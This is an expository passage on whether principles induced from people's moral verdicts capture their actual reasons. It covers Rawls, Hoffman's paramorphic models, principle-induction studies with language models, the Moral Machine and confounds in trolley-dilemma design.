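In 1951, Rawls described an explication as the set of principles that would reproduce competent judges' verdicts. This requires less than tacit knowledge of the principles. Rawls set aside what caused the verdicts, so the judges need not have used the principles, even unconsciously.

Some of Rawls's other remarks in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* suggest that the principles should also be ones people use. One ground for accepting principles, he writes, is that competent judges "seem to apply them intuitively", and he expects to show that the principles are "implicit" in their judgments. He compares ethics with the study of inductive reasoning, where he says we hope to find the principles of weighing evidence "which are actually used". But his procedure doesn't check whether anybody uses the principles. An explication that reproduced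 every judgment would be satisfactory by his definition even if no judge had ever reasoned that way.

For Rawls, a judgment can be intuitive even if it follows from applying a common-sense rule, such as that promises ought to be kept. Ana's verdicts could come straight from this rule and still be intuitive in his sense. Rawls also wanted the explication to cover many people's judgments, so that individual leanings would tend to cancel out. This makes sense if the aim is to find reasonable principles, but it is a drawback if the aim is to find a particular person's reasons, because that person's leanings may be the thing to explain.

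Rawls gives endorsement a larger role. He tests a principle partly by whether competent judges come to accept it after open discussion and after comparing it with their own judgments. When the two conflict, the judges sometimes give up the judgment. In his example, people blame someone for a character trait he could not have avoided, but often withdraw the blame when others point out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. Their agreement supports the rule as a principle, but they were not following it when they blamed him.

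In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared our sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A linguist needs concepts the speaker has never heard of to describe that ability, and Rawls expected a theory of justice to need such concepts too. He also wanted principles that would lead us to both our judgments and the reasons we give for them. He had not asked for the reasons in 1951. The requirement still concerned what would happen if we applied the principles.

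The legal scholar John Mikhail developed the comparison into a research programme. He distinguishes operative principles, which are at work in a person when she makes moral judgments, from express principles, which she states when she describes or justifies them. An operative principle is more than an operative factor, which may affect a judgment only by putting the judge in a bad temper, as it did with Ruth. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Rawls accepted the linguists' distinction between operative and express principles. This reading fits what Rawls wrote in 1971 better than what he wrote in 1951. Hauser, Young and Cushman adopted the term "operative principles" for experimental work in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* (2007).

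### Stated rules that may not be in use

Moral psychologists have found people whose verdicts match a principle they cannot state. The opposite also seems to happen, when people can state a rule that fits their verdicts but show no sign of having used it. Cushman and Greene's *The Philosopher in the Theater* describes a brain-scanning study of the common view that it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. Cushman and colleagues looked at the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that neuroscientists associate with the deliberate application of rules. If people excuse omissions by consciously applying a rule, those who draw the sharpest line between acts and omissions should show the most activity there when they judge omissions. Instead, Cushman and colleagues found the most activity in people who condemned omissions almost as severely as acts.

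On their interpretation, people condemn harmful acts automatically and need extra thought to condemn harmful omissions. If so, the rule about acts and omissions describes a difference that existed before anyone applied a rule. The evidence is indirect, because the brain region is involved in many kinds of controlled thinking and we can't tell from its activity what somebody was thinking. But it does count against the simplest account, in which people look up a rule and follow it.

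Endorsement can also depend on the cases a person has just judged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy a pair of dilemmas. In one, an agent saves five people by using someone as a tool, for instance by throwing him in front of a runaway boxcar. In the other, the agent diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person as a side effect. At the end, the researchers asked whether participants endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats the two kinds of killing as morally different. Those who had seen the diversion first were about 30% more likely to endorse it than those who had seen the throwing first. The effect was as strong among people with doctorates who specialised in ethics.

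Showing a person an induced principle and asking whether she agrees may not be a reliable way to validate it. Suppose Ana has just condemned six people who broke promises and excused six who did not. If she then reads "breaking promises is wrong" and agrees, the stories the researcher chose may have influenced her answer. Her agreement would be more informative if she gave it a month later, or before reading any of the stories.

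### Equations that predict a clinician

Judgment researchers faced the problem of fit without process decades before anybody induced principles with language models. The psychologist Paul Hoffman studied how clinicians combine information about patients, such as test scores, into a judgment. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described a clinician with an equation of the form

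*J* = *A*₁*X*₁ + *A*₂*X*₂ + … + *A*ₖ*X*ₖ,

where *J* is the judgment, each *X* is a piece of information and each *A* is a weight that the researcher chooses to make the equation match the clinician's judgments as closely as possible. More complicated versions multiply pieces of information together, for clinicians who read one score differently depending on another.

Hoffman used "mental process" to mean only a function that predicts the judgments from the information. He called such a description paramorphic, a word he borrowed from mineralogy. Two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, an equation can reproduce a clinician's judgments without sharing the structure of her thinking.

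Hoffman also showed that a score's weight can give a wrong impression of whether a clinician used it. In one example, score 1 correlates 0.4 with the judgments, score 2 has zero correlation with them, and the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting equation gives score 1 a weight of 0.8 and score 2 a weight of −0.566, and score 2 would get this weight even if the clinician had never seen it. He proposed using a "relative weight" instead, which is the score's weight times its correlation with the judgments, divided by the share of variation in the judgments that the whole equation accounts for. Here, the relative weight is 1 for score 1 and zero for score 2.

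The remedy fails when two pieces of information always go together, as in Ana's stories. With two predictors, the weight of the first is

(*r*₀₁ − *r*₀₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²),

where *r*₀₁ and *r*₀₂ are the correlations of each predictor with the verdicts and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In Ana's case, all three equal 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The equation fits her verdicts perfectly with all the weight on promises, all of it on distress, or any split between them.

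New cases can solve that problem without solving Hoffman's other one. Suppose Ana reads stories for the two empty cells of her table and excuses everyone in them. Across all the stories, she now condemns only people who both break a promise and leave somebody in distress. She might reach these verdicts by giving each feature half a point and condemning anyone who scores more than 0.8. Or she might first check for a broken promise, excuse the agent if there is none, and otherwise check for distress. Both procedures give the same verdicts on all four kinds of story, so more verdicts on such stories can't distinguish them. Reading times might, because she could stop early with the second procedure.

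In this case the equation could misrepresent the procedure and still be right that the broken promises and the distress both counted against the six people. It would be less reliable about the stories in which she excused the agent. The points count a victim's distress slightly against an agent who made no promise, whereas someone using the checks would never consider the distress in that case.

### The standard for "actual reasons"

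The claim that "breaking promises is wrong" captures Ana's actual reason is therefore stronger than the claim that it fits her verdicts. The stronger claim requires that the broken promises affected her verdicts and that she held them against the people who broke them. Quine's standard for guidance is too high for this purpose, because it implies that a child who is furious at a broken promise but can't put a rule into words isn't guided by any principle. The method also doesn't have to recover exactly how Ana combines the promise with everything else.

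Showing that Ana holds the principle as a general view takes more evidence. The broken promise might be her reason in six cases even though she has no settled opinion about promises to strangers or promises to do something trivial. Evidence for the general view would come from how her verdicts change together when she learns something or changes her mind about promises, and from how she treats promises when nobody is asking for verdicts.

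Some purposes don't require knowing people's actual reasons. A publisher who wants to predict how Ana will rate the next batch of stories by the same author needs only a principle that fits her past ratings, provided the new stories resemble the old ones. A hospital ethics committee that wants a written policy can induce a rule from its members' past decisions and ask them to criticise it. If they accept the rule after proper discussion, it can serve as their policy even if no member had thought of it before.

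## What agreement with verdicts shows

Researchers who induce principles usually judge them by how well they reproduce the verdicts. That can mean any of three measures, which Clifford and colleagues define for pairs of chatbot answers and which work in much the same way for moral cases. A principle's *coverage* is the share of cases to which it applies. Its *accuracy* is the share of those cases in which it gives the same verdict as the person. *Reconstruction accuracy* is a measure of a whole list of principles together with a procedure for applying them. It is the share of all cases in which the procedure arrives at the person's verdict:

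RA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ],

where *n* is the number of cases, *y*ᵢ is the person's verdict on case *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the verdict that the procedure gives, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose that Ben judges eight people and a model proposes three principles. In the table, a dash means that the principle does not apply.

| What the agent did | Ben's verdict | "Breaking a promise is wrong" | "Lying is wrong" | "Preventing an injury makes an act permissible" |
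|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to help a friend move, watched football instead | wrong | wrong | – | – |
| Returned a book a day later than promised | fine | wrong | – | – |
| Lied about a colleague to get her job | wrong | – | wrong | – |
| Broke a promise to repay a loan and lied about it | wrong | wrong | wrong | – |
| Missed a promised lunch to drive a bleeding stranger to hospital | fine | wrong | – | fine |
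| Lied to a violent man about where his wife was | fine | – | wrong | fine |
| Took the last free seat on a bus | fine | – | – | – |
| Mocked a stranger's stammer | wrong | – | – | – |

The promise principle applies to four of the eight cases, so its coverage is 50%. Ben condemned the agent in two of those four, so its accuracy is also 50%. The lying principle has 37.5% coverage and 67% accuracy. The injury principle applies to only two cases and matches Ben's verdict in both, so it has 25% coverage and 100% accuracy.

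To calculate reconstruction accuracy, we also have to decide what happens when two principles conflict and when none applies. If we decide each case by the most accurate principle that applies, and excuse the person when none does, the list reproduces six of Ben's eight verdicts, or 75%. If we instead condemn everyone who broke a promise or lied, whatever else they did, it reproduces four. Excusing everyone, without using any principles, would also reproduce four.

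If we drop the promise principle and again let the most accurate principle decide, the score is still 75%, because the shorter list gets the football fan wrong and the late book right. The two lists therefore tie, although Ben may well have condemned the football fan because he broke a promise. Ben may even have held the missed lunch against the driver but thought that the bleeding stranger mattered more. That case still counts as a mistake when we measure the promise principle's accuracy, even though the principle would have captured a real consideration that something else outweighed. Because the promise principle gets two cases right and two wrong, the filter in the usual induction recipe would probably remove it.

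High scores can also come from luck if the researcher chooses and tests the principles on the same cases. Suppose a model proposes 400 principles to explain one person's nine choices, and each principle applies to every choice and has a 50% chance of matching it. Each principle then has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all nine, so we should expect about 0.8 perfect matches among the 400, even if none of the principles has anything to do with the person.

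In Clifford and colleagues' study, one model induced principles from AlpacaEval, a set of people's choices between two answers to the same instruction. Half of the thirty principles on the final list each applied to no more than about two of the 520 pairs of answers that the researchers used to choose them. The average accuracy of the thirty was 88% on those 520 pairs and 59% on 128 held-out pairs.

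### Tests in which the researchers know the rule

Findeis and colleagues generated two more sets of choices from known rules besides the one about pets, colours and ice cream. Each set has ten pairs for each of three rules, and they ran the method six times on each set. For comparison, they had the same language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, pick the better answer in each pair without any list.

| Rules behind the choices | Share reproduced without a list | Share reproduced with the induced list |
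|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary standards: prefer true, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| The ordinary standards with every choice reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

These scores are for the same thirty pairs that the lists were induced from. Relative to the comparison, the induced lists did worst on the ordinary standards, where the model already agreed with every choice and a list could only lower its score. The 92.2% is therefore no evidence that the principles on the list are right. Models often agree with moral verdicts in the same way. A language model hardly needs a principle to condemn someone who steals from the till, so a high score on such cases may only show that the model and the person agree. The reversed set is a much better test, because the model on its own would have got every choice wrong.

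Findeis and colleagues also induced principles from 65 AlpacaEval pairs with the human preferences reversed, and tested them on 65 other reversed pairs. GPT-4o reproduced 26.9% of the reversed choices without a list of principles and 66.4% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same lists, went from 35.9% to only 39.5%. The share of choices a list reproduces can thus depend on which model applies it.

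Even GPT-4o's improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. When Findeis and colleagues simply took the answer GPT-4o had rejected without the list, they matched 72.3% of the reversed choices, compared with 66.4% using the induced principles. In discussing a related result, they suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's choices even on pairs that no principle covers. If so, some of the 66.4% may come from a general reversal that the list merely triggered.

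Reproducing the choices is also different from recovering the rules. There were three rules behind the arbitrary tastes, but lists of three principles reproduced only 75% of the choices on average, compared with 86.7% for lists of five and 90% for lists of ten. The gain from five to ten is small compared with the differences between runs, but someone choosing the list length by score would still pick more than three principles.

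The paper gives one of the rules for the arbitrary tastes as green over blue, but two of the five principles on the best-scoring list favour blue. A model that followed them would have chosen wrongly on all ten T-shirt pairs and scored at most 67%, yet the best run scored 96.7%. Most likely, the data favoured blue and the paper has the rule the wrong way round. If so, the method was right about the choices, and its critics can find this out only because they can compare the list with a stated rule.

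Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tried to improve the method and tested it on a harder set. They took five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper and 150 harmful answers that people had rejected. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to fit one of the principles, and the rewritten version counted as the preferred one. They induced principles from 100 pairs and tested them on the other 50.

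The first new version of the recipe prompts the model for more general principles and keeps the most typical principle in each cluster, whereas the original keeps a random one. The second also groups pairs of answers that differ in similar ways, then has the model propose principles for three pairs at a time. The original recipe reproduced 92% of the held-back choices, compared with 94% and 93% for the new versions. With 50 test pairs, each pair counts for two percentage points, so these scores are practically the same.

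Henneking and Beger also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each induced list resembled the true one. The original recipe and the version with more general principles both scored 5.0, and the version that groups pairs scored 5.4. So the list rated closest to the true one was not the one that reproduced the most choices, though the differences are small. The ratings are rough, since the true list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself.

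Henneking and Beger included a control, a list of unrelated principles such as preferring cats to dogs, which reproduced 62.5% of the choices in this test. They suspect that the model is reluctant to pick a harmful answer whatever principles it is given. On a set of real human choices about harmless answers, the unrelated list scored 56.6%, and the three induced lists scored between 60.5% and 60.8%. The induced principles therefore beat chance by over ten points but the unrelated list by about four.

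Even the good results in these tests come from a best case for principle induction. The rules existed, were short, and had already been put into words. Every choice followed its rule, and only one rule decided each pair, so the method never had to work out how anyone weighs a promise against an injury. Language models also wrote the answers, so the answers differed in ways that language models readily produce and are probably good at noticing. Ben's reasons might lack all of these advantages. He may have no settled rule, or he may have been careless in the case of the late book.

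Success would also depend on the cases. If a computer generated Ana's twelve verdicts from a rule about promises, the method could still return the rule about distress. So a recovery test can show that a method finds a rule when the cases allow it to, but not whether a particular set of human verdicts allows it.

### Equal scores for different principles

Scores are much lower on human choices. Clifford and colleagues tested the recipe with six language-model set-ups on each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public compare chatbots on their own questions. A model working from the induced principles reproduced 64.5% of held-back choices on average.

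They then refined the principles. They dropped weak candidates early and had a model rewrite each middling one after showing it some pairs on which the principle had succeeded and some on which it had failed. The refined lists reproduced 65.5% of the verdicts. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the one-point gain could be chance.

The individual principles improved much more than reconstruction accuracy did. With DeepSeek v3.1 on Chatbot Arena, for example, their average coverage of the held-back pairs rose from 24.9% to 55.1% and their average accuracy from 58.5% to 67.9%, while reconstruction accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.7%. Principles can overlap, and a model applying a vague list can fill the gaps with its own judgment. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the reconstruction accuracy comes from the model that applies the principles. When they replaced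 that model with a simple majority count, the unrefined lists reproduced 60.7% of the verdicts and the refined lists 64.6%.

Meanwhile, the content of the lists changed greatly. One unrefined list for AlpacaEval favours answers with bullet points, professional language and more specific hashtags. The refined list favours correct and complete answers that keep to any quantities the user asked for. The content also depends on how principles are chosen from the same pool. Clifford and colleagues compared picking the principles with the best individual records against picking ones that correct each other's mistakes. The unrefined lists scored 64.1% and 64.5%, but the principles with the best records were often near-copies of one another.

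If we read these lists as reasons, one implies that the people who made the AlpacaEval choices cared about bullet points, and the other implies that they cared about correctness. Both could be partly true, since a reader may like a correct answer and also find bullet points easier to follow. Or bullet points may be common in good answers, and so predict the choices without having influenced anyone. The scores fit both explanations equally well.

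You can also tell little from the scores about how often two lists agree with each other. The two PRISM lists with almost tied scores were each wrong on about 34% of the same 400 held-back choices. They could have given almost identical answers, if they were wrong on nearly the same choices, or disagreed on about 68% of them, if they never made the same mistake. A researcher could learn more by asking people about the choices on which the lists disagree.

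Such lists are also hard to read as any one person's reasons. According to Findeis and colleagues, 1,396 people contributed to PRISM, so a principle that fits the whole set describes the group. If half of them always wanted more detail and the other half always wanted less, a principle about detail would match about half the choices and look useless, even though each person chose consistently.

The wording of a principle does not determine its meaning. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured in about 72% of cases. When the same model applied the same principles twice, it agreed with itself only about 80% of the time. A score therefore partly measures how one particular model reads the principles.

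### The Moral Machine

The largest test of principles against moral choices used no language model. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered about 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website in ten languages, chose whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when each option would kill a different group.

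According to *The Moral Machine experiment*, the dilemmas centre on nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- the young or the elderly
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- fit people or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

The Moral Machine produced millions of different dilemmas, so its nine factors appear in many combinations, whereas Ana's twelve stories contained only two combinations of promise and distress. Some Moral Machine dilemmas also include characters, such as criminals, pregnant women and doctors, whom the researchers did not tie to any of the nine factors.

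Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million of these decisions, all of them choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started with a simple model in which each group has a value, and people tend to save the group with the higher one:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ.

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* in the group and *u*ᵢ is how much people value one such character. Each *f*ₘ is 1 if a moral principle bears on the group and 0 if not, and *λ*ₘ is the principle's strength. The model has two principles of this kind, a penalty if the car must swerve to save the group and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. The probability of saving the group on the left is then

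P(left) = e^*v*(left) / (e^*v*(left) + e^*v*(right)).

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. If the left group's value is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network, a flexible program that can learn almost any pattern, on the same information about each dilemma that the simple model used. The network had over three thousand adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the simple model. It predicted worse than the simple model when trained on little data, but better once it had enough. The simple model must therefore have been missing some regular way in which people respond to that information.

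The dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from people's choices can show what the model is missing, but in a very large collection the biggest gaps are often errors in the data. In the dilemma with the largest gap, the simple model predicted that people would save a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive and let the car hit a dog and three cats. Over 99% of 649 participants had apparently done the opposite. The neural network's prediction was close to the simple model's, so Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the data were wrong.

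They therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw decisions. The reasoning goes like this. Let *f* be the true pattern in people's choices, *g* the simple model and *σ*² the variance of the random noise. The average squared gap between the decisions and the simple model is then

E[(*f* − *g*)²] + *σ*²,

so it includes noise that no model could predict. A network trained on enough data makes errors too, but smaller ones, and a large gap between its predictions and the simple model's is more likely to be a real omission.

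Because of such gaps, Agrawal and colleagues added principles about how the two groups differ, for instance in sex or age. These principles closed much of the distance between the simple model and the network. The researchers then identified three subtler effects, which they named criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in separate preregistered experiments.

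This is a good way to narrow the search. The network's success shows that the 22 numbers were not enough, and its largest disagreements with the simple model show where to look. But the network does not supply the missing principle. Agrawal and colleagues note that such models do not necessarily give insight into how people think, and the researchers themselves looked at the gaps and thought of sex and age. Somebody else might have described the same gaps in other terms and closed them equally well. One participant may respond to an elderly character's age and another to her frailty, but a network that receives only the label "old woman" cannot distinguish the two reasons.

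Averages can also hide differences between participants. Suppose that 60% of participants save a woman rather than a man when everything else is equal. Everybody might lean slightly that way, or one participant in five might always save the woman while the rest don't care and choose at random (20% + 40% = 60%). "Women should be spared" would be a principle for every participant in the first case and for only a fifth of them in the second, but the simple model would fit the average equally well in both.

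Still, the website decided who stood on the crossing, so if choices varied with a factor across many dilemmas, that factor probably did change some people's choices. This is better evidence of a factor's influence than anything in Ana's stories, and the separate experiments add to it. But it is evidence about a large group's choices, and doesn't show whether a given participant thought the factor was a reason to save anyone.

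### What a good fit rules out

Suppose that Ana judges a hundred new stories by the same author. A model given the principle "breaking promises is wrong" reproduces 97 of her verdicts, while a model given no list reproduces 70 and a model given an unrelated list reproduces 68. Luck and the model's default moral judgments are both very poor explanations for the 97 matches. Her verdicts follow a pattern related to promises or to whatever accompanies them in these stories. If "taking more than your share is wrong" reproduces only 55, that principle can't be the whole explanation of how she judged.

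A principle with a low score could still be part of the explanation. Ana may strongly object to greed but have seen it in only three of the hundred stories. A low score is evidence against a principle as a complete account of the verdicts. It is much weaker evidence against the principle as one of several reasons, especially if the principle applies to few cases or other considerations often outweigh it.

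We also should not always prefer the list that gets the last few verdicts right. Adding an exception for friends improved the fit to the shopkeeper Ruth's verdicts, but the exception was not part of the reason she had in mind. Ana's three remaining verdicts may come from a similar bias, a story she misread, or a second principle, and a list could score higher by fitting verdicts from any of these sources.

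The 97% agreement with verdicts does not rule out the principle "causing distress is wrong" if someone cries in every case where a promise is broken. Whether more verdicts can help therefore depends on how the cases were written.

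## Misleading correlations in sets of moral cases

People who write moral cases usually want clear verdicts. A psychologist who wants readers to condemn a broken promise may add a disappointed child or an agent who shrugs at complaints, and leave such details out of stories where she wants readers to excuse the agent. Some of these correlations come from life, since broken promises do upset people. Others come from the writer's habits, such as giving every villain a short temper.

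Filtering cases after they are written can also introduce a confound. Suppose a researcher writes 25 stories for each of the four cells in Ana's table, so that broken promises and distress are unrelated. She then keeps only the stories on which at least 80% of volunteers agree. The volunteers agree about the stories that have both features or neither, and disagree about the rest. In the 50 stories she keeps, every broken promise comes with distress, the correlation she designed the set to avoid. The filtered set looks better than the original because its verdicts are more consistent.

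### How an idle feature can win

Mira reads 100 stories set in an office. She condemns everyone who betrays a secret and nobody else. The characters who betray secrets usually pick up a phone to do it, so phone use correlates with her verdicts even though it isn't her reason for them.

| | Agent uses a phone | No phone |
|---|---|---|
| Betrays a secret | 45 stories, all condemned | 5 stories, all condemned |
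| Betrays nothing | 5 stories, all excused | 45 stories, all excused |

Mira has nothing against phones. Still, let *p* be the share of stories in which she condemns the agent, *a* the share of those stories that contain a phone, and *b* the share of the other stories that contain one. A rule that condemns everybody who uses a phone then matches

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

of her verdicts, which here is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%. A feature can score well even if it has no relation to the verdicts. If Mira condemned 90 agents out of 100, and every story mentioned the weather, a rule against people in stories that mention the weather would also score 90%.

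"Betraying a secret is wrong" would match all 100 verdicts, so a procedure that recognised every betrayal would prefer it. But the word "phone" appears in the text, while a reader may have to infer the betrayal from a friend lowering her voice before she spoke. If the model that applies the principles misses 12 of the 50 betrayals, the correct principle matches only 88 verdicts. The filter in the usual method subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the phone principle scores 45 − 5 = 40 and the betrayal principle scores 38 − 0 = 38.

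The right principle may not even be proposed, because the model that proposes principles has about ten words for each one, which favours features with short names. A researcher would probably reject a principle about phones as ridiculous, but she would be less likely to reject "causing distress is wrong", which sounds like something Ana might believe.

### Personal and impersonal harm

The best-documented example in moral psychology began with two dilemmas similar to the boxcar pair that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, which saves five people but kills one, and disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response, and looked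 for evidence of this in brain scans and response times.

Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of just two dilemmas, so the researchers needed a whole set like the footbridge and another like the side track. They therefore had to decide which features made a dilemma like one or the other. In a later reply to critics, Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, writes that they did not know and "hazarded a guess". They called a dilemma personal if the proposed act would

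- lead to serious bodily harm,
- befall a particular person or members of a particular group, and
- not work by deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else.

Two coders applied these criteria to the moral dilemmas in a battery of 60 moral and non-moral questions. The personal set included stealing one person's organs to save five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included keeping the money from a lost wallet. So the two sets differed in much more than how the harm came about, since keeping the money kills no one.

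Greene et al. ran two experiments with nine students in each. In the second, participants who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who disapproved, and there was no such difference for the other dilemmas. Greene et al. thought that the approvers were slow because they had to answer against their own emotional response. To check whether people are simply slower to give unusual answers, they added personal dilemmas in which approval was the usual answer, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will bring enemy soldiers to kill everyone in hiding, and found that approval was still slow.

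*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) identified a confound that Greene and colleagues (2001) had missed. Greene and colleagues had reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to disapprove of them. The reanalysis examined the dilemmas one by one and found that a small number produced the whole effect. In these, the personal harm had no serious justification. For example, nearly everyone quickly said it was inappropriate to murder an annoying architect. In the dilemmas with a real conflict, such as the footbridge, approving took no longer than disapproving.

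Suppose, for example, that there are 20 personal dilemmas. Twelve are hard, participants split evenly on them, and every answer takes six seconds. The other eight are like the architect, and everybody disapproves in four seconds. The average approval then takes six seconds, and the average disapproval takes (6 × 6 + 8 × 4) / 14 ≈ 4.9 seconds. Approval looks more than a second slower, although it isn't slower in any dilemma.

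The architect case would also mislead someone who induces principles from verdicts. Everyone condemns killing him, which supports "harming someone up close is wrong" and "killing without a good reason is wrong" equally. If the personal set contains enough such cases, the first principle will look strong whether or not closeness matters to people.

Greene accepted the reanalysis and called it excellent detective work, but he rejected the larger conclusion that his theory had lost its support. The theory holds that moral judgment involves two processes, an automatic emotional one and a slower controlled one. By the time he replied, he and his colleagues had run another experiment using only dilemmas with a real conflict. Doing a second mental task at the same time made participants slower to approve of the harm but not slower to disapprove of it. This result doesn't depend on dividing the dilemmas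 into personal and impersonal ones.

Greene also lists other proposals about what makes the footbridge dilemma different. The difference may be that the harm is intentional, that it is more direct, or that it involves physical contact. It may also be that the agent acts on the victim rather than on the trolley, or that he intentionally harms the victim with the force of his own muscles. Greene points out that the dual-process theory could be right whichever of these features provokes the emotion. But an induced principle has to specify one of them, and the verdicts on the two dilemmas fit them all.

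### Saving more lives always means acting

The footbridge and side track cases also both require action to save more lives and inaction to avoid killing anyone. The same is true of most sacrificial dilemmas, which are cases in which one person could die for the sake of several. Psychologists label the choice to act "utilitarian", after the view that we should bring about the best overall outcome, and the refusal "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good.

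Crone and Laham (2017), in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences*, object that dilemmas in which acting saves more lives confound a moral code with a preference for action. Someone who prefers to act and someone who wants to save the most lives will give the same answers. Separating the two requires dilemmas in which doing nothing saves more lives.

The most widely used design of this kind, from the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, combines two yes-or-no features to make four kinds of dilemma. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) explains the design and proposes changes to it.

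| | The sacrifice would save several lives | The sacrifice would only spare people mild discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| You decide whether to carry it out | Outcomes favour acting, the norm against killing favours doing nothing | Both favour doing nothing |
| It is under way and you decide whether to stop it | Outcomes favour doing nothing, the norm favours acting | Both favour acting |

Standard sacrificial dilemmas all belong in the top left cell. In the model, a participant goes by outcomes with probability *C*. Otherwise she goes by the norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. In the top left cell she therefore acts with probability

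*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Someone who decides by outcomes half the time and by the norm the other half (*C* = 0.5, *N* = 1) acts in half of the standard dilemmas, and so does someone who tosses a coin (*C* = 0, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.5). In the top right cell, the first person never kills to spare people mild discomfort, while the second does so half the time.

The extra cells have changed at least one conclusion about real people. In standard dilemmas, people with more psychopathic traits tend to choose the "utilitarian" answer more often. Studies that used all four cells usually found that these people are less restrained by the norm against killing and also less influenced by whether the sacrifice does more good than harm. A model given only their answers to standard dilemmas could reasonably propose the principle "save as many lives as possible". That principle would fit their answers,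 even though they have less of the concern it describes than other people do.

A contribution on moral dilemmas to the online *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* traces the mistake to an inference from philosophers to people in general. Philosophers with roughly utilitarian views endorse sacrifices more often than their colleagues, but it doesn't follow that everyone who endorses a sacrifice does so for utilitarian reasons. Kahane, Everett and colleagues go further in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. How best to measure utilitarian concern is still in dispute.

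New dilemmas designed to separate the features may also differ from the old ones in other ways. Bostyn et al. (2021) studied only harmful acts in their own research, on the grounds that preventing harm to somebody involves a different psychology from causing it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer add that the model assumes outcomes influence people equally in all four cells, although five lives surely matter more to people than mild discomfort. Four cells are still much better than one because, for instance, they can rule out that someone is answering by coin toss, but a difference between cells could be due to anything that changed between them.

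### Answers that people could not give

The answers people are allowed to give can mislead as well as the cases they are shown. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car would spare. A visitor who thought a pedestrian's sex or social status should make no difference had no way to say so. Her choices were recorded in the same way as those of someone who believes women should be spared first.

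The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in a reply published in 2020. When they gave people the option of treating the two groups equally, people often took it. The original choices could still accurately show whom people would save if they had to pick. But "spare women before men" would be a poor account of the values of somebody who would have refused to pick. The equal option may have its own bias, since nobody will criticise you for choosing it.

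Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer compared formats for sacrificial dilemmas and favoured letting participants opt out when they feel conflicted. This is useful for principle induction because a skipped case shows that no principle settled the matter for that person, which a forced verdict of "wrong" or "permissible" hides.

### Wording and order

Machine-learning researchers have found similar problems in the text of moral cases. ETHICS is a benchmark of test questions in five areas of moral judgment. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, wanted to compare the reasons that people and language models give, and judged much of ETHICS too shallow for the purpose. A reader could settle many items from factual plausibility or from "shallow lexical cues", single words that give the answer away. If most of the condemned people in a dataset "stole" or "screamed"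 and most of the others "asked", a program can do well without working out who did what to whom.

The researchers kept 500 items, 100 from each area. Among the everyday wrongs, they chose items in which the wrong depended on something like harm, dishonesty or a violation of trust. Among the excuses, they chose items where the reader has to think about how the excuse bears on the duty. They did not rewrite any items, and they warn that the selection may reflect their own view of what counts as morally substantive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to induce principles. If researchers keep cases because they seem to be about trust, "violating trust is wrong" will appear in the results partly because of that selection.

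A cue like "stole" may merely correlate with a verdict that the reader reached by following the story, whereas in a framing effect the presentation changes the verdict. In earlier work, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that the norm against killing influenced participants differently depending on whether they had to carry out a killing or stop one already under way. A participant might defend the difference by saying that failing to stop a killing is less bad than killing. If she can't defend it, her verdict depended on something she would not accept as a reason, and a principle that mentions only the killing will fail to predict it.

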